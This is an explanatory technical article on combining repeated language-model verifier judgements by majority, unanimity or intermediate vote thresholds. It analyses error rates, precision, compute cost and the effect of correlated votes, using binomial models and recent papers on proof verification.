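# Majority and unanimity voting over repeated model judgements: accuracy and compute cost

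## Repeated judgements, vote thresholds and the two kinds of error

Developers often use a large language model to check work produced by another model or a person, such as a mathematical proof, a database query or an exam answer. The checking model judges each item correct or incorrect, but it sometimes gives the opposite judgement when asked about the same item again. The usual remedy is to ask several times and put the judgements to a vote. The developer must then choose how many "correct" votes an item needs to be accepted. Requiring more votes lets fewer wrong items through but rejects more correct ones.

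### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier is a language model, or a procedure built on one, that judges whether an item is correct. Often it is little more than a prompt. The prompt used in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains a problem, a proposed solution and a checklist, which includes whether the solution reaches the required conclusion and whether the conditions of each cited theorem hold. It also instructs the model to forgive small errors that are easy to fix. The model replies "true", or "false" with a short description of the worst error. Each reply is one vote, and the verdict is the single accept-or-reject decision based on all the votes on an item.

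Other verifiers differ mostly in wording. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts CORRECT and INCORRECT, while *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses PASS and REJECT. Outside mathematics, the verifier in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reads a question, the answer options and another model's choice, then returns correct or incorrect and an estimated probability that the choice is right.

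To score a verifier, researchers need items whose correctness they already know. For proofs, they rely on human grades and choose a cutoff for counting a proof as correct. Huang and colleagues count a proof from the IMO-GradingBench benchmark as correct only if it earned all 7 points, so a verifier that accepts a proof with 6 points has made an error. When Naik and colleagues moved the cutoff to 6 points, most models' scores changed.

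### Why the same question gets two answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one (Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Verifiers usually write out some reasoning before the judgement, so one different token early on can change whether the verifier notices an error. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 to get varied replies.

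Each item has an acceptance probability, q, which is the chance that one vote accepts it. A simple, correct proof might have q close to 1, a proof with a glaring error q close to 0, and a proof with a well-hidden error a value in between. Repeating the question only improves the estimate of q. If a flawed proof has a q of 0.9, about ninety out of a hundred votes will wrongly accept it.

Naik and colleagues measured how much such votes vary by asking each model about the same proof three times. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, gave the same answer all three times on 76.8% of the proofs in one dataset, while frontier models were more consistent.

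Much of the other evidence comes from a related task, in which the model reads two responses and picks the better one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave 29 such comparisons to two OpenAI models, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of replies went against the majority reply for that comparison. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model eight comparisons exceeded 20%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so some of the flips may come from the order and not from sampling. A majority of 11 replies was enough, on average, to match the 50-reply majority 95% of the time, but this measures only repeatability, since the 50-reply majority could still be wrong.

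Repeated verdicts can still differ at temperature 0. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. Thinking Machines identify this varying load as the main reason that hosted models give different outputs at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 through one cloud platform, again on pairs of responses. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped its verdict on about 5% of items, and the rates for the four judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

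Users can no longer set the temperature on many current models. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only with reasoning switched off and otherwise returns an error, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. Anyone who uses these models as reasoning verifiers therefore gets sampled votes.

### The t-of-k rule

Suppose a verifier casts k votes on an item. The t-of-k rule accepts the item if at least t of those votes accept it, and otherwise rejects it. The number t is the vote threshold. Three settings have names:

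- Majority rule accepts when more than half of the votes accept, so it needs 3 of 5, or 7 of 12. A 6–6 tie rejects.
- Unanimous acceptance sets t = k, which makes a single rejection a veto. Huang and colleagues call this pessimistic verification.
- Unanimous rejection sets t = 1. One acceptance is enough, and only a full set of rejections turns the item away. Nie and colleagues call this optimistic voting.

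The threshold can also be set between a bare majority and unanimity. Naik and colleagues required 8 of 12 votes in their best system, one more than a bare majority. An item with nine acceptances out of twelve would pass at that threshold and under majority rule, but fail under unanimity.

For a fixed set of votes, raising the threshold t can turn accepted items into rejected ones, but never the reverse. False acceptances (wrong items that the rule accepts) therefore cannot increase, and false rejections (correct items that it rejects) cannot decrease. Nie and colleagues similarly note that moving their own threshold selects a different point on the verifier's trade-off curve without changing the curve.

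Under unanimous acceptance, each extra vote is another chance of a veto, so the rule gets stricter as k grows, while under unanimous rejection it gets more lenient. Majority rule keeps the threshold at half the votes, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which it becomes more reliable as independent voters are added.

Some votes may be missing because a call failed or the reply was unreadable. An 8-of-14 rule treats a missing vote as a rejection, while a rule that rejects an item after v rejections treats it as an acceptance. The two rules are equivalent when no votes are missing and t = k − v + 1, but they can differ a lot when some are. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used 14 model validators and at first had 9.7% of values missing. After repairs reduced that to 3.5%, the largest error of their majority rule across six models whose outputs they had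 annotated fell from 14.8% to 4.8%.

### Self-consistency is a different vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced another kind of majority vote, called self-consistency. A model works through the same question many times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the output. If seven attempts at a sum end in 42 and three end in 37, the output is 42.

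That procedure chooses among many solutions without examining any of them. It also needs final answers short enough to compare, which rules out proofs, since two correct proofs of one theorem rarely match. In a threshold vote, the model judges only whether a single given item is correct. One of the two possible errors may be much more harmful than the other, so there can be good reason to set the threshold above or below half.

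Confusingly, Naik and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean the share of proofs on which all repeated verdicts agree. This measures how steady a verifier is, but it also falls as the number of repeats grows, because more verdicts have to match.

### Measuring the two errors

The true positive rate (TPR, or T in formulas) is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong items that it rejects, and F = 1 − TNR is the share of wrong items that it accepts. These rates can describe a single vote or a whole voting rule. For a single vote, T is the average of q over the correct items and F is the average of q over the wrong ones.

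Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also depends on the base rate p, the share of items that are correct. This makes it a poor guide when correct items are rare. If 50 of 1,000 attempted solutions to hard problems are correct (p = 0.05), a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 accepts 45 of the correct solutions and rejects 760 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80.5%. A verifier that rejects every solution scores 95%. Nie and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on accuracy in scientific discovery, where valid solutions are typically scarce.

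Two common measures avoid the trap by ignoring the base rate. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of TPR and TNR. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A verifier that rejects everything has TPR = 0 and TNR = 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 but its balanced F1 is 0. Balanced F1 is lower when the two rates are unequal because it is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller rate than the ordinary average is. On 300 graded proofs, Huang and colleagues found that a single vote from GPT-5-mini had a TPR of 0.923 and a balanced F1 of 0.780, which implies a TNR of only about 0.675 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.80.

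Neither measure shows which way a verifier errs. A verifier with T = 0.96 and F = 0.36 has the same balanced accuracy (0.80) and balanced F1 (0.768) as one with T = 0.64 and F = 0.04. For this reason, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which tests unanimous committees of models on 492 database queries, plots both acceptance rates beside its summary score, Youden's J, which is T − F, or twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

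### Precision when few items are correct

Someone who receives the accepted items usually wants to know what share of them are correct. That share is the precision:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The numerator is the share of items that are both correct and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted. Of the 1,000 solutions, the verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 accepts 45 correct ones and 190 wrong ones, so its precision is 45/235, or 19%. If half the solutions were correct, its precision would be 82%.

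With so few correct items, F matters far more than T. Raising T from 0.9 to 1 lifts the precision only to 21%, while halving F to 0.1 lifts it to 32%. Among accepted items, the number of correct ones for each wrong one is p/(1 − p) multiplied by T/F. Halving F doubles this ratio, but raising T to 1 increases it by only a ninth. A voting rule can change T/F but not p/(1 − p).

The two verifiers with identical balanced scores differ in precision on the same 1,000 solutions. The lenient one accepts 48 correct and 342 wrong solutions, a precision of 12%. The strict one accepts 32 correct and 38 wrong, a precision of 46%. Which is better depends on the job. A mathematician with time to read 70 proofs would want the strict verifier, but it rejects 18 of the 50 correct solutions. Nie and colleagues give priority to limiting that loss. They measure reading effort by the reciprocal of precision, which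 is the number of accepted items an expert must review for each correct one. This is about 8 for the lenient verifier and 2 for the strict one.

### "False negative" has two opposite meanings

Huang and colleagues, like Nie and colleagues, treat a correct solution as the "positive" case, so a false negative is a correct proof that the verifier rejects. Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for a flawed proof that the verifier accepts, and "false positive" for a correct proof that it rejects. Their false negative rate therefore measures the opposite error from the other two papers'. Nie and colleagues hold the false negative rate to 5%, which means that the verifier rejects at most 5% of correct solutions. Naik and colleagues report a rate of 0.14 for one of their systems, which means that it accepts 14% of flawed proofs.

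"False rejection" and "false acceptance" each mean the same thing under either convention. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses another term, "sensitivity", for the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts.

### What k votes cost

The model rereads the item and reasons about it afresh for every full vote, so k votes cost about k times as much as one. Using GPT-5-mini, Huang and colleagues found that one vote on a proof used the equivalent of about 3,000 output tokens and cost 0.6 cents, while twelve votes used about 35,700 and cost 7.1 cents. Costs grow quickly in systems that check many candidates. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's proof-writing workflows put each candidate proof through 64 separate checks, and that a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls.

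Time need not grow in the same way. No vote depends on another, so with enough computing capacity all k can run at once and take only as long as the slowest. Huang and colleagues kept the number of simultaneous requests fixed, and the time per proof rose from about 6 seconds to 79. Running the votes one after another is slower but lets the system stop as soon as the verdict is certain, which under unanimous acceptance means at the first rejection.

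## What the mathematics predicts when votes are independent

The simplest model of repeated verification assumes that votes are independent, that every correct item is accepted with the same probability T, and that every wrong item is accepted with the same probability F. Real verifiers depart from this because some errors are harder to spot than others, and votes on a hard item tend to be wrong together. The model still gives exact predictions for every voting rule, which experimenters can compare with real votes.

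### The binomial formula

If each of k votes accepts with probability q, the chance that exactly j of them accept is C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k−j). Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j votes are the acceptances. There are five ways to choose four votes out of five, for example. The chance that a t-of-k rule accepts the item is the sum of these terms:

P(accept) = Σ C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k−j), for j from t to k

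Setting q = T gives the TPR of the whole rule, and setting q = F gives its false acceptance rate, 1 − TNR.

For example, a verifier might cast five independent votes, each accepting a correct item with probability 0.9 and a wrong item with probability 0.4. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a correct item passes if it gets exactly four acceptances (probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328) or five (0.9⁵ = 0.590), so the TPR is 0.919. A wrong item passes with probability 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.087, so the TNR is 0.913. The table gives both rates for every threshold, for this verifier and for a weaker one that accepts wrong items with probability 0.6.

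| Rule | TPR | TNR (F = 0.4) | Balanced accuracy (F = 0.4) | TNR (F = 0.6) | Balanced accuracy (F = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 1 of 5 (unanimous rejection) | >0.999 | 0.078 | 0.539 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 2 of 5 | >0.999 | 0.337 | 0.668 | 0.087 | 0.543 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.991 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.663 | 0.791 |
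| 5 of 5 (unanimous acceptance) | 0.590 | 0.990 | 0.790 | 0.922 | 0.756 |

With F = 0.4, majority rule cuts false rejections from 10% to under 1%, but it reduces false acceptances only from 40% to 32%. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept an item accepts 1% of wrong items and rejects 41% of correct ones, about four times as many as a single vote rejects. The 4-of-5 rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single vote and has the highest balanced accuracy.

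### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

Condorcet published the best-known result about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. If each voter is independently right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with group size and approaches 1. The theorem applies to odd group sizes, which rule out ties.

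One can see why by adding votes two at a time. Suppose a verifier has already voted 2m − 1 times, and each vote is right with probability r. Two more votes can change the majority only if the sides were one vote apart and both new votes go to the side that was behind. Subtracting the chance of spoiling a right majority from the chance of rescuing a wrong one gives the change in the majority's reliability:

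C(2m − 1, m) × [r(1 − r)]^m × (2r − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so each extra pair of votes helps if r is above one half and hurts if it is below. For correct items in the example, r is 0.9, and the majority's reliability rises from 0.9 with one vote to 0.972 with three and 0.991 with five. For wrong items, r is 0.6, and reliability rises from 0.6 to 0.648 and 0.683. Reliability rises slowly when r is this close to one half. Majority rule needs 45 votes to reject as large a share of wrong items as the 4-of-5 rule rejects with five.

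Laplace described the reverse case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If each member of an assembly is more likely to err than not, the majority will probably be wrong, and this becomes more likely as the assembly grows. The weaker verifier's votes on wrong items are right only 40% of the time, so a majority of five accepts 68.3% of wrong items, compared with 60% for a single vote. Requiring all five votes to accept still cuts the rate to 0.6⁵ = 7.8%, because F^k shrinks as k grows for any F below 1.

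The weaker verifier's overall accuracy hides this problem. If half the items are correct, a single vote is right 65% of the time. Majority accuracy rises to 66.2% with three votes, then falls to 65.4% with five, 62.3% with eleven and about 51% with 101, when the majority accepts nearly everything. Condorcet's theorem does not apply, even though a single vote is right more than half the time, because it requires the votes to be independent overall, and these are independent only among correct items and among wrong items taken separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version for this situation, which requires each vote to be right more than half the time on each kind of item. For a verifier, that means T above one half and F below it. To know whether majority voting will help, a developer therefore has to measure the two rates separately.

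### Why a threshold on the count is the best rule

If the votes are independent and all have the same T and F, no rule for combining them can beat a threshold on the number of acceptances. This includes rules that give the first vote extra weight or accept only certain patterns of votes.

The argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a vote record if the item is correct divided by its probability if the item is wrong. For independent votes it is a product with one factor per vote:

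likelihood ratio = (T/F)^j × ((1 − T)/(1 − F))^(k−j)

In the 0.9/0.4 example, each acceptance multiplies the ratio by 2.25 and each rejection divides it by 6. The order of the votes does not matter, so the count j contains all the information the votes provide about the item. A rejection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance, since two acceptances multiply the ratio by only about 5.1, not quite enough to cancel one rejection.

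With five votes, a correct item is 57.7 times as likely as a wrong one to get five acceptances and 4.27 times as likely to get four. The ratio falls to 0.32 for three acceptances and 0.02 for two. Majority rule does badly for this verifier because it passes items with three acceptances, and a wrong item is about three times as likely as a correct one to get exactly that count. If half of all items are correct, 76% of those with exactly three acceptances are wrong.

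Now suppose the developer can tolerate a fixed rate of false acceptances and wants the highest TPR within that limit. Accepting a vote record raises the false acceptance rate by the probability that a wrong item produces that record, and raises the TPR by the probability that a correct item does. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so the best rule accepts the records with the highest ratio first. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, after the 1933 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The ratio rises with the number of votes to accept whenever T exceeds F, so the best rule accepts unanimous records first, then those with one rejection, and so on, which amounts to a threshold on the number of votes to accept.

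The limit may fall between the false acceptance rates of two adjacent thresholds. *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification* (2026), which applies the lemma to counts of this kind, handles the borderline count by randomising. With a 5% limit in the example, the optimal rule accepts every item with five acceptances and a random 52% of those with four, for a TPR of 0.760. A developer who wants to avoid randomising can add a sixth vote and require five acceptances, which gives a false acceptance rate of 4.1% and a TPR of 0.886.

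Counting votes equally is no longer optimal when the judges differ in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives the best weights for independent judges that are each as accurate on correct items as on wrong ones. A judge that is right with probability r should get weight ln(r/(1 − r)). A judge that is right 90% of the time therefore gets a weight of 2.20, against 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so the better judge should prevail even if five of the weaker ones disagree. Repeated votes from one model with one prompt don't need different weights, at least when they are treated as tosses of the same coin.

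### Choosing the threshold

The lemma shows that some threshold is best, but which one depends on how common correct items are and how harmful each kind of error is. Sah and Stiglitz studied the same choice in economics in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). They compared organisations that approve projects in different ways, weighing the rejection of good projects against the acceptance of bad ones, and asked how much consensus a committee should require.

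Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply this approach to AI verifiers. They combine the base rate p and the two costs in a single number:

κ = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection)

Raising the threshold from t to t + 1 changes the verdict only for items with exactly t acceptances. The change pays if the likelihood ratio for that count is below κ, since accepting those items then does more harm than good on average. The best threshold is therefore the smallest count whose likelihood ratio reaches κ. Taking logarithms of the ratio gives it directly, as the smallest whole number t for which

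t ≥ [ln κ + k × ln((1 − F)/(1 − T))] / [ln(T/F) + ln((1 − F)/(1 − T))]

If no count below k qualifies, unanimity is the best threshold. If κ is so large that even a unanimous vote falls short of it, the best policy is to reject everything without running the verifier.

For T = 0.9 and F = 0.4, the formula reduces to t ≥ 0.688k + 0.384 ln κ. If half the solutions are correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, κ is 1 and the best threshold for five votes is 4. If only 5% are correct, κ rises to 19 and the best threshold is 5, which is unanimity. Among 1,000 solutions of which 50 are correct, requiring unanimity leads to about 30 errors (20 correct solutions rejected and 10 wrong ones accepted). Requiring only four of five votes leads to about 87 errors, nearly all of them wrong solutions accepted.

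That result can reverse if rejecting a correct solution is worse than accepting a wrong one. If it is as bad as accepting ten wrong ones, κ falls to 1.9 and 4 of 5 is best again. If it is as bad as accepting a hundred, κ falls to 0.19 and majority rule is best. A cap on false rejections has a similar effect. The 5% cap that Nie and colleagues use would rule out 4 of 5 in this example, because that rule rejects 8.1% of correct items.

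The formula also separates the effect of κ from that of k. In the example, multiplying κ by 13.5 raises the threshold by one vote, whether the verifier votes five times or fifty. The part that depends on k is proportional to k, so with many votes the best threshold approaches about 69% of them, whatever the value of κ. For the weaker verifier, with F = 0.6, it approaches about 77%. The limit is one half only if a single vote is equally reliable on correct and incorrect items (T = 1 − F), and a more lenient verifier needs a stricter rule than majority.

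### What happens as votes are added

If the threshold is a fixed share of the votes between F and T, both error rates approach zero as k grows, because the share of votes accepting a correct item approaches T and the share accepting a wrong item approaches F. For the weaker verifier, a 15-of-20 rule has a TPR of 0.989 and a TNR of 0.874. A majority of the same 20 votes would accept about three quarters of wrong items, because one half is below both F and T for this verifier.

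Unanimity behaves differently because its threshold is always 100%. Li and Hai prove that as votes are added, unanimous acceptance eventually rejects everything, including correct items, while a rule requiring a fixed number of acceptances eventually accepts everything. If each vote accepts a correct item with probability T = 0.9, the true positive rate of unanimous acceptance falls to 0.478 with seven votes, 0.282 with twelve and 0.122 with twenty. Unanimity can be useful with a small number of votes, k, but k then has to be chosen as carefully as a threshold would be.

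The prediction that both errors vanish assumes that every wrong item has the same acceptance probability, q. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if q differs between items, a majority vote over many judgements accepts every item whose q is above one half, including any that are wrong.

### Chains of steps that must all be right

The choice of rule matters more when one wrong acceptance can ruin a long piece of work. If each accepted step in a derivation has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step derivation has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how much checking it takes to keep a derivation reliable as it grows.

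In this procedure, a model writes a candidate for the next step and a verifier checks it k times. If the candidate passes the vote, the model keeps it and moves on. If not, the model tries again from the same point, and the run stops if a set number of candidates for one step fail. Allowing more retries makes the run less likely to get stuck but does not make the accepted steps more reliable, which requires a better generator or a stricter check.

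Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. Under unanimous acceptance, the odds that an accepted candidate is wrong are

((1 − p)/p) × (F/T)^k

For a chain of N steps to have a fixed chance of being entirely right, the error rate per accepted step must fall in proportion to 1/N. This requires (T/F)^k to grow in proportion to N, so the number of checks per candidate, k, grows only logarithmically with N and is about ln N / ln(T/F) plus a constant.

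The trouble is that correct candidates must also survive all those checks, and they do so with probability T^k. Substituting the required k shows that this probability shrinks in proportion to N^(−γ), where

γ = −ln T / ln(T/F)

Liu and colleagues describe acceptance as becoming polynomially rare, so the model has to write on the order of N^γ candidates for each step. With N steps and about log N checks per candidate, the total compute is of order N^(1+γ) log N, ignoring constant factors. The log N factor applies only if the verifier completes all k checks on every candidate instead of stopping at the first rejection.

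For T = 0.9 and F = 0.4, γ is 0.105/0.811 = 0.13, so a chain ten times as long needs about 35% more candidates per step. Raising F to 0.6 doubles γ to 0.26. γ is also very sensitive to T. If the verifier accepts only 60% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones (T = 0.6, F = 0.4), γ is 1.26 and total compute grows faster than the square of the chain's length.

Majority rule avoids this growth if T is above one half and F is below it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that a majority of k checks accepts a wrong candidate with probability at most e^(−2k(1/2 − F)²). On the order of log N checks per candidate therefore make errors rare enough. Correct candidates also become more likely to pass as k grows, so the expected number of candidates per step stays bounded. The total compute is of order N log N.

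These results describe how the number of checks grows with chain length, but they omit constant factors, which can be large. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps, half of all candidates are correct, T is 0.9 and F is 0.4. Suppose also that at most one accepted step in 100,000 may be wrong, which keeps the chance of any wrong step under 1%. Unanimity achieves this with 15 checks per candidate. Only 21% of correct candidates pass, so each step takes about ten candidates and 146 checks. Because F is close to one half, a majority vote needs about 450 checks per candidate to be equally safe, or about 900 per step. That is six times as many as unanimity, and with this verifier majority voting needs fewer checks only for chains of billions of steps.

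A threshold between majority and unanimity is better than either. A 21-of-25 rule meets the same standard, passes 90% of correct candidates and needs about 55 checks per step. Stopping each vote as soon as its outcome is settled reduces the number of checks for all three rules, most of all for unanimity, but leaves their order unchanged. Any fixed threshold between F and T achieves the same N log N growth as majority rule. For the weaker verifier, with F = 0.6, majority voting could not keep a long chain reliable however many checks it used, while a 75% threshold could.

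Liu and colleagues state the assumptions behind their result:

- The values of p, T and F are the same at every correctly reached step and do not change with the length of the chain.
- T is below 1 and F is above 0, since a perfect rate of either kind needs a separate calculation.
- Each retry is a fresh draw, unaffected by the candidates already rejected.
- The run ends when the retries for a step run out. This limits the calls wasted after an undetected error, when the later steps may be impossible to complete.
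- Repeated checks of one candidate are independent once its correctness is given.

Their own experiments, on pairs of mathematics problems and on arithmetic, use different procedures and do not test these cost predictions. The last assumption, that the checks are independent, is the most doubtful for language models. Liu and colleagues point out that different random seeds do not guarantee independence, because all the checks read the same candidate and may misunderstand it in the same way. If they do, the chance of a false acceptance need not fall exponentially as checks are added, under either unanimity or majority rule.

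## What the mathematics predicts when votes share the same mistakes

A verifier that accepts 40% of wrong proofs overall may accept one of them almost every time and another almost never. The item-level model therefore lets q differ from item to item, and T and F are averages across items. Votes on the same item are still independent. Srinivasan Iyengar works out what this means for majority voting in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*.

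### How differences in q make votes correlated

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of wrong items have q = 0.05 and the other 60%, the deceptive ones, have q = 0.75, so F is 0.47. If the first vote accepts a wrong item, there is a 96% chance that the item is deceptive and a 72% chance that a second vote also accepts it. If the first vote rejects the item, the chance that the second accepts it is 25%. Two votes on the same item therefore tend to agree, although neither influences the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people, whose votes are correlated when they share evidence, even if they vote in secret; for a verifier, the shared evidence is the item itself.

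For a randomly chosen wrong item, the chance that two votes both accept is the average of q², which exceeds F² by the variance of q. Dividing this excess by the variance of a single vote gives the correlation between votes:

ρ = Var(q) / [F(1 − F)]

In the example, ρ is 0.1176/0.2491, or 0.47. It would be 0 if all wrong items had the same q, as assumed in the previous section. It would be 1 if every q were 0 or 1, because each later vote would then repeat the first. Correct items have their own correlation, calculated with T in place of F.

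The table shows how correlation affects the earlier verifier, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.4, if q follows a beta distribution and ρ is 0.5 for both correct and wrong items. Beta distributions are a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and Iyengar also uses them.

| Rule | TPR (ρ = 0) | TPR (ρ = 0.5) | TNR (ρ = 0) | TNR (ρ = 0.5) | Balanced accuracy (ρ = 0) | Balanced accuracy (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
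| One vote | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.991 | 0.916 | 0.683 | 0.611 | 0.837 | 0.763 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.870 | 0.913 | 0.718 | 0.916 | 0.794 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimous acceptance) | 0.590 | 0.790 | 0.990 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

With correlated votes, a majority of five is barely better than a single vote. Requiring unanimous acceptance lets through 17% of wrong items, compared with 1% if the votes were independent, but it rejects only 21% of correct items, compared with 41%. Unanimity also replaces 4 of 5 as the rule with the highest balanced accuracy, so a developer who used the binomial formula would choose too lenient a threshold for this verifier.

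### What unlimited votes can reveal

As votes accumulate, the share that accept an item approaches q, the probability that a single vote accepts it, and the votes provide no other information about the item. If a correct proof and a flawed one both have q = 0.75, more votes will not distinguish them, because rereading a proof does not improve the verifier's judgement of it. Even with unlimited votes, a voting rule can therefore do no better than a rule that knows every q exactly, and the accuracy of that rule depends on how much the q values of correct and wrong items overlap.

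One can see this by splitting the variance of a single vote on a wrong item into two parts:

F(1 − F) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

The first part of the variance comes from differences between items, and averaging does not change it. The second part comes from randomness between votes on the same item, and averaging k votes divides it by k. In Iyengar's example the first part is 0.118 and the second is 0.131, so unlimited votes would remove only a little over half of the variance.

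As the number of votes grows, the share that accept an item approaches q, so a majority vote eventually accepts every item with q above one half and rejects every item with q below it. With an odd number of votes, an item with q at exactly one half passes half the time. In the limit, the rule's TPR is the share of correct items with q above one half, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items with q above one half. Similarly, a rule that requires 80% of the votes eventually accepts every item with q above 0.8 and rejects every item with q below it.

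When q, the probability that a single vote passes an item, is far from one half, the majority reaches a consistent verdict with few votes. A wrong item with q = 0.75 passes a five-vote majority about 90% of the time and a nine-vote majority about 95% of the time. When q = 0.55, the majority still rejects the item about 16% of the time with 101 votes.

An F below one half is no longer enough for majority voting to work, as it was when all wrong items were identical. In the example F is 0.47, but the false acceptance rate of majority voting rises towards 0.6 as votes are added, because for 60% of wrong items a single vote is more likely than not to accept the item.

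Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give a similar warning about human voters. In their example, half the problems are easy, and each voter has a 0.99 probability of getting them right. The other half are slightly misleading, and the probability is 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, a majority of 101 about 71%, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%, because larger groups are more likely to get the misleading problems wrong.

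They also prove a condition under which adding votes never lowers majority accuracy. Let r be the chance that one vote on an item is right, which is q for a correct item and 1 − q for a wrong one. The condition is that r exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. As votes are added, accuracy approaches the share of items with r above one half, plus half the share with r at exactly one half. A verifier can therefore meet the condition and still be wrong on a fixed share of items, however many votes it uses.

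### When majority voting lowers precision

For a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio F/T, and it falls as that ratio rises. Write T₁ and F₁ for the acceptance rates of one vote, and Tₖ and Fₖ for those of a majority of k. Iyengar's Proposition 2 follows directly: majority voting lowers precision exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Precision falls if voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The base rate affects how far precision falls, but not whether it falls. Iyengar found that the pooled rates from recorded votes by eight language models met the condition for a fall on the maths benchmark MATH-500 but not on the science benchmark GPQA.

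To complete the example, 40% of all items are correct, and of these, 90% always pass and 10% never do. With extra votes, the acceptance rate for correct items stays at 0.9, while the rate for wrong items rises from 0.47 to 0.6. The table compares the resulting precision with the precision that the previous section's independent model predicts from T = 0.9 and F = 0.47.

| Number of votes | Majority rule | Majority rule, as the independent model predicts | Unanimous acceptance |
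|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.587 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.598 | 0.808 |
| 9 | 0.513 | 0.610 | 0.930 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under majority voting, a developer who measured T and F and trusted the independent model would expect more votes to help, but the extra votes would make the results worse. Unanimous acceptance does well because each extra vote is another chance to reject an incorrect item with q = 0.75, while any correct item that passes one vote passes them all.

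The ranking reverses in Iyengar's counterexample, where every correct item has q = 0.6 and the wrong items are unchanged. In the limit, majority voting still raises false acceptances by a factor of 1.28, but it raises true acceptances by a factor of 1.67, so precision rises from 0.460 to 0.526. Requiring five unanimous votes would cut precision to 0.27, because the verifier is more likely to accept the deceptive wrong items than the correct ones. With many votes, a 70% threshold would accept only wrong items.

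When votes share mistakes, the proof that a threshold on the count is the best rule also requires the likelihood ratio to rise with the count, which a developer can check on labelled items. The order of the votes still carries no information, so only the count matters, but a higher count is not always better evidence that an item is correct. In the first example, correct items get either no acceptances or all five, so an item with four acceptances must be wrong, while an item with none still has an 18% chance of being correct.

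### Wrong items that always pass

Unanimity reached a precision of 1 in the example only because every wrong item had some chance of a rejection. If a wrong item has q = 1, it passes at every threshold. In the next table, some of the deceptive items have q = 1 instead of q = 0.75, and everything else is unchanged.

| Share of wrong items with q = 1 | One vote | Unanimous acceptance, 5 votes | Unanimous acceptance, limit |
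|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.561 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.548 | 0.733 | 0.857 |
| 30% | 0.524 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 60% | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Majority rule has a limit of 0.500 in every row. In the last row, where every deceptive item always passes, requiring five unanimous votes does no better than taking the majority of many votes.

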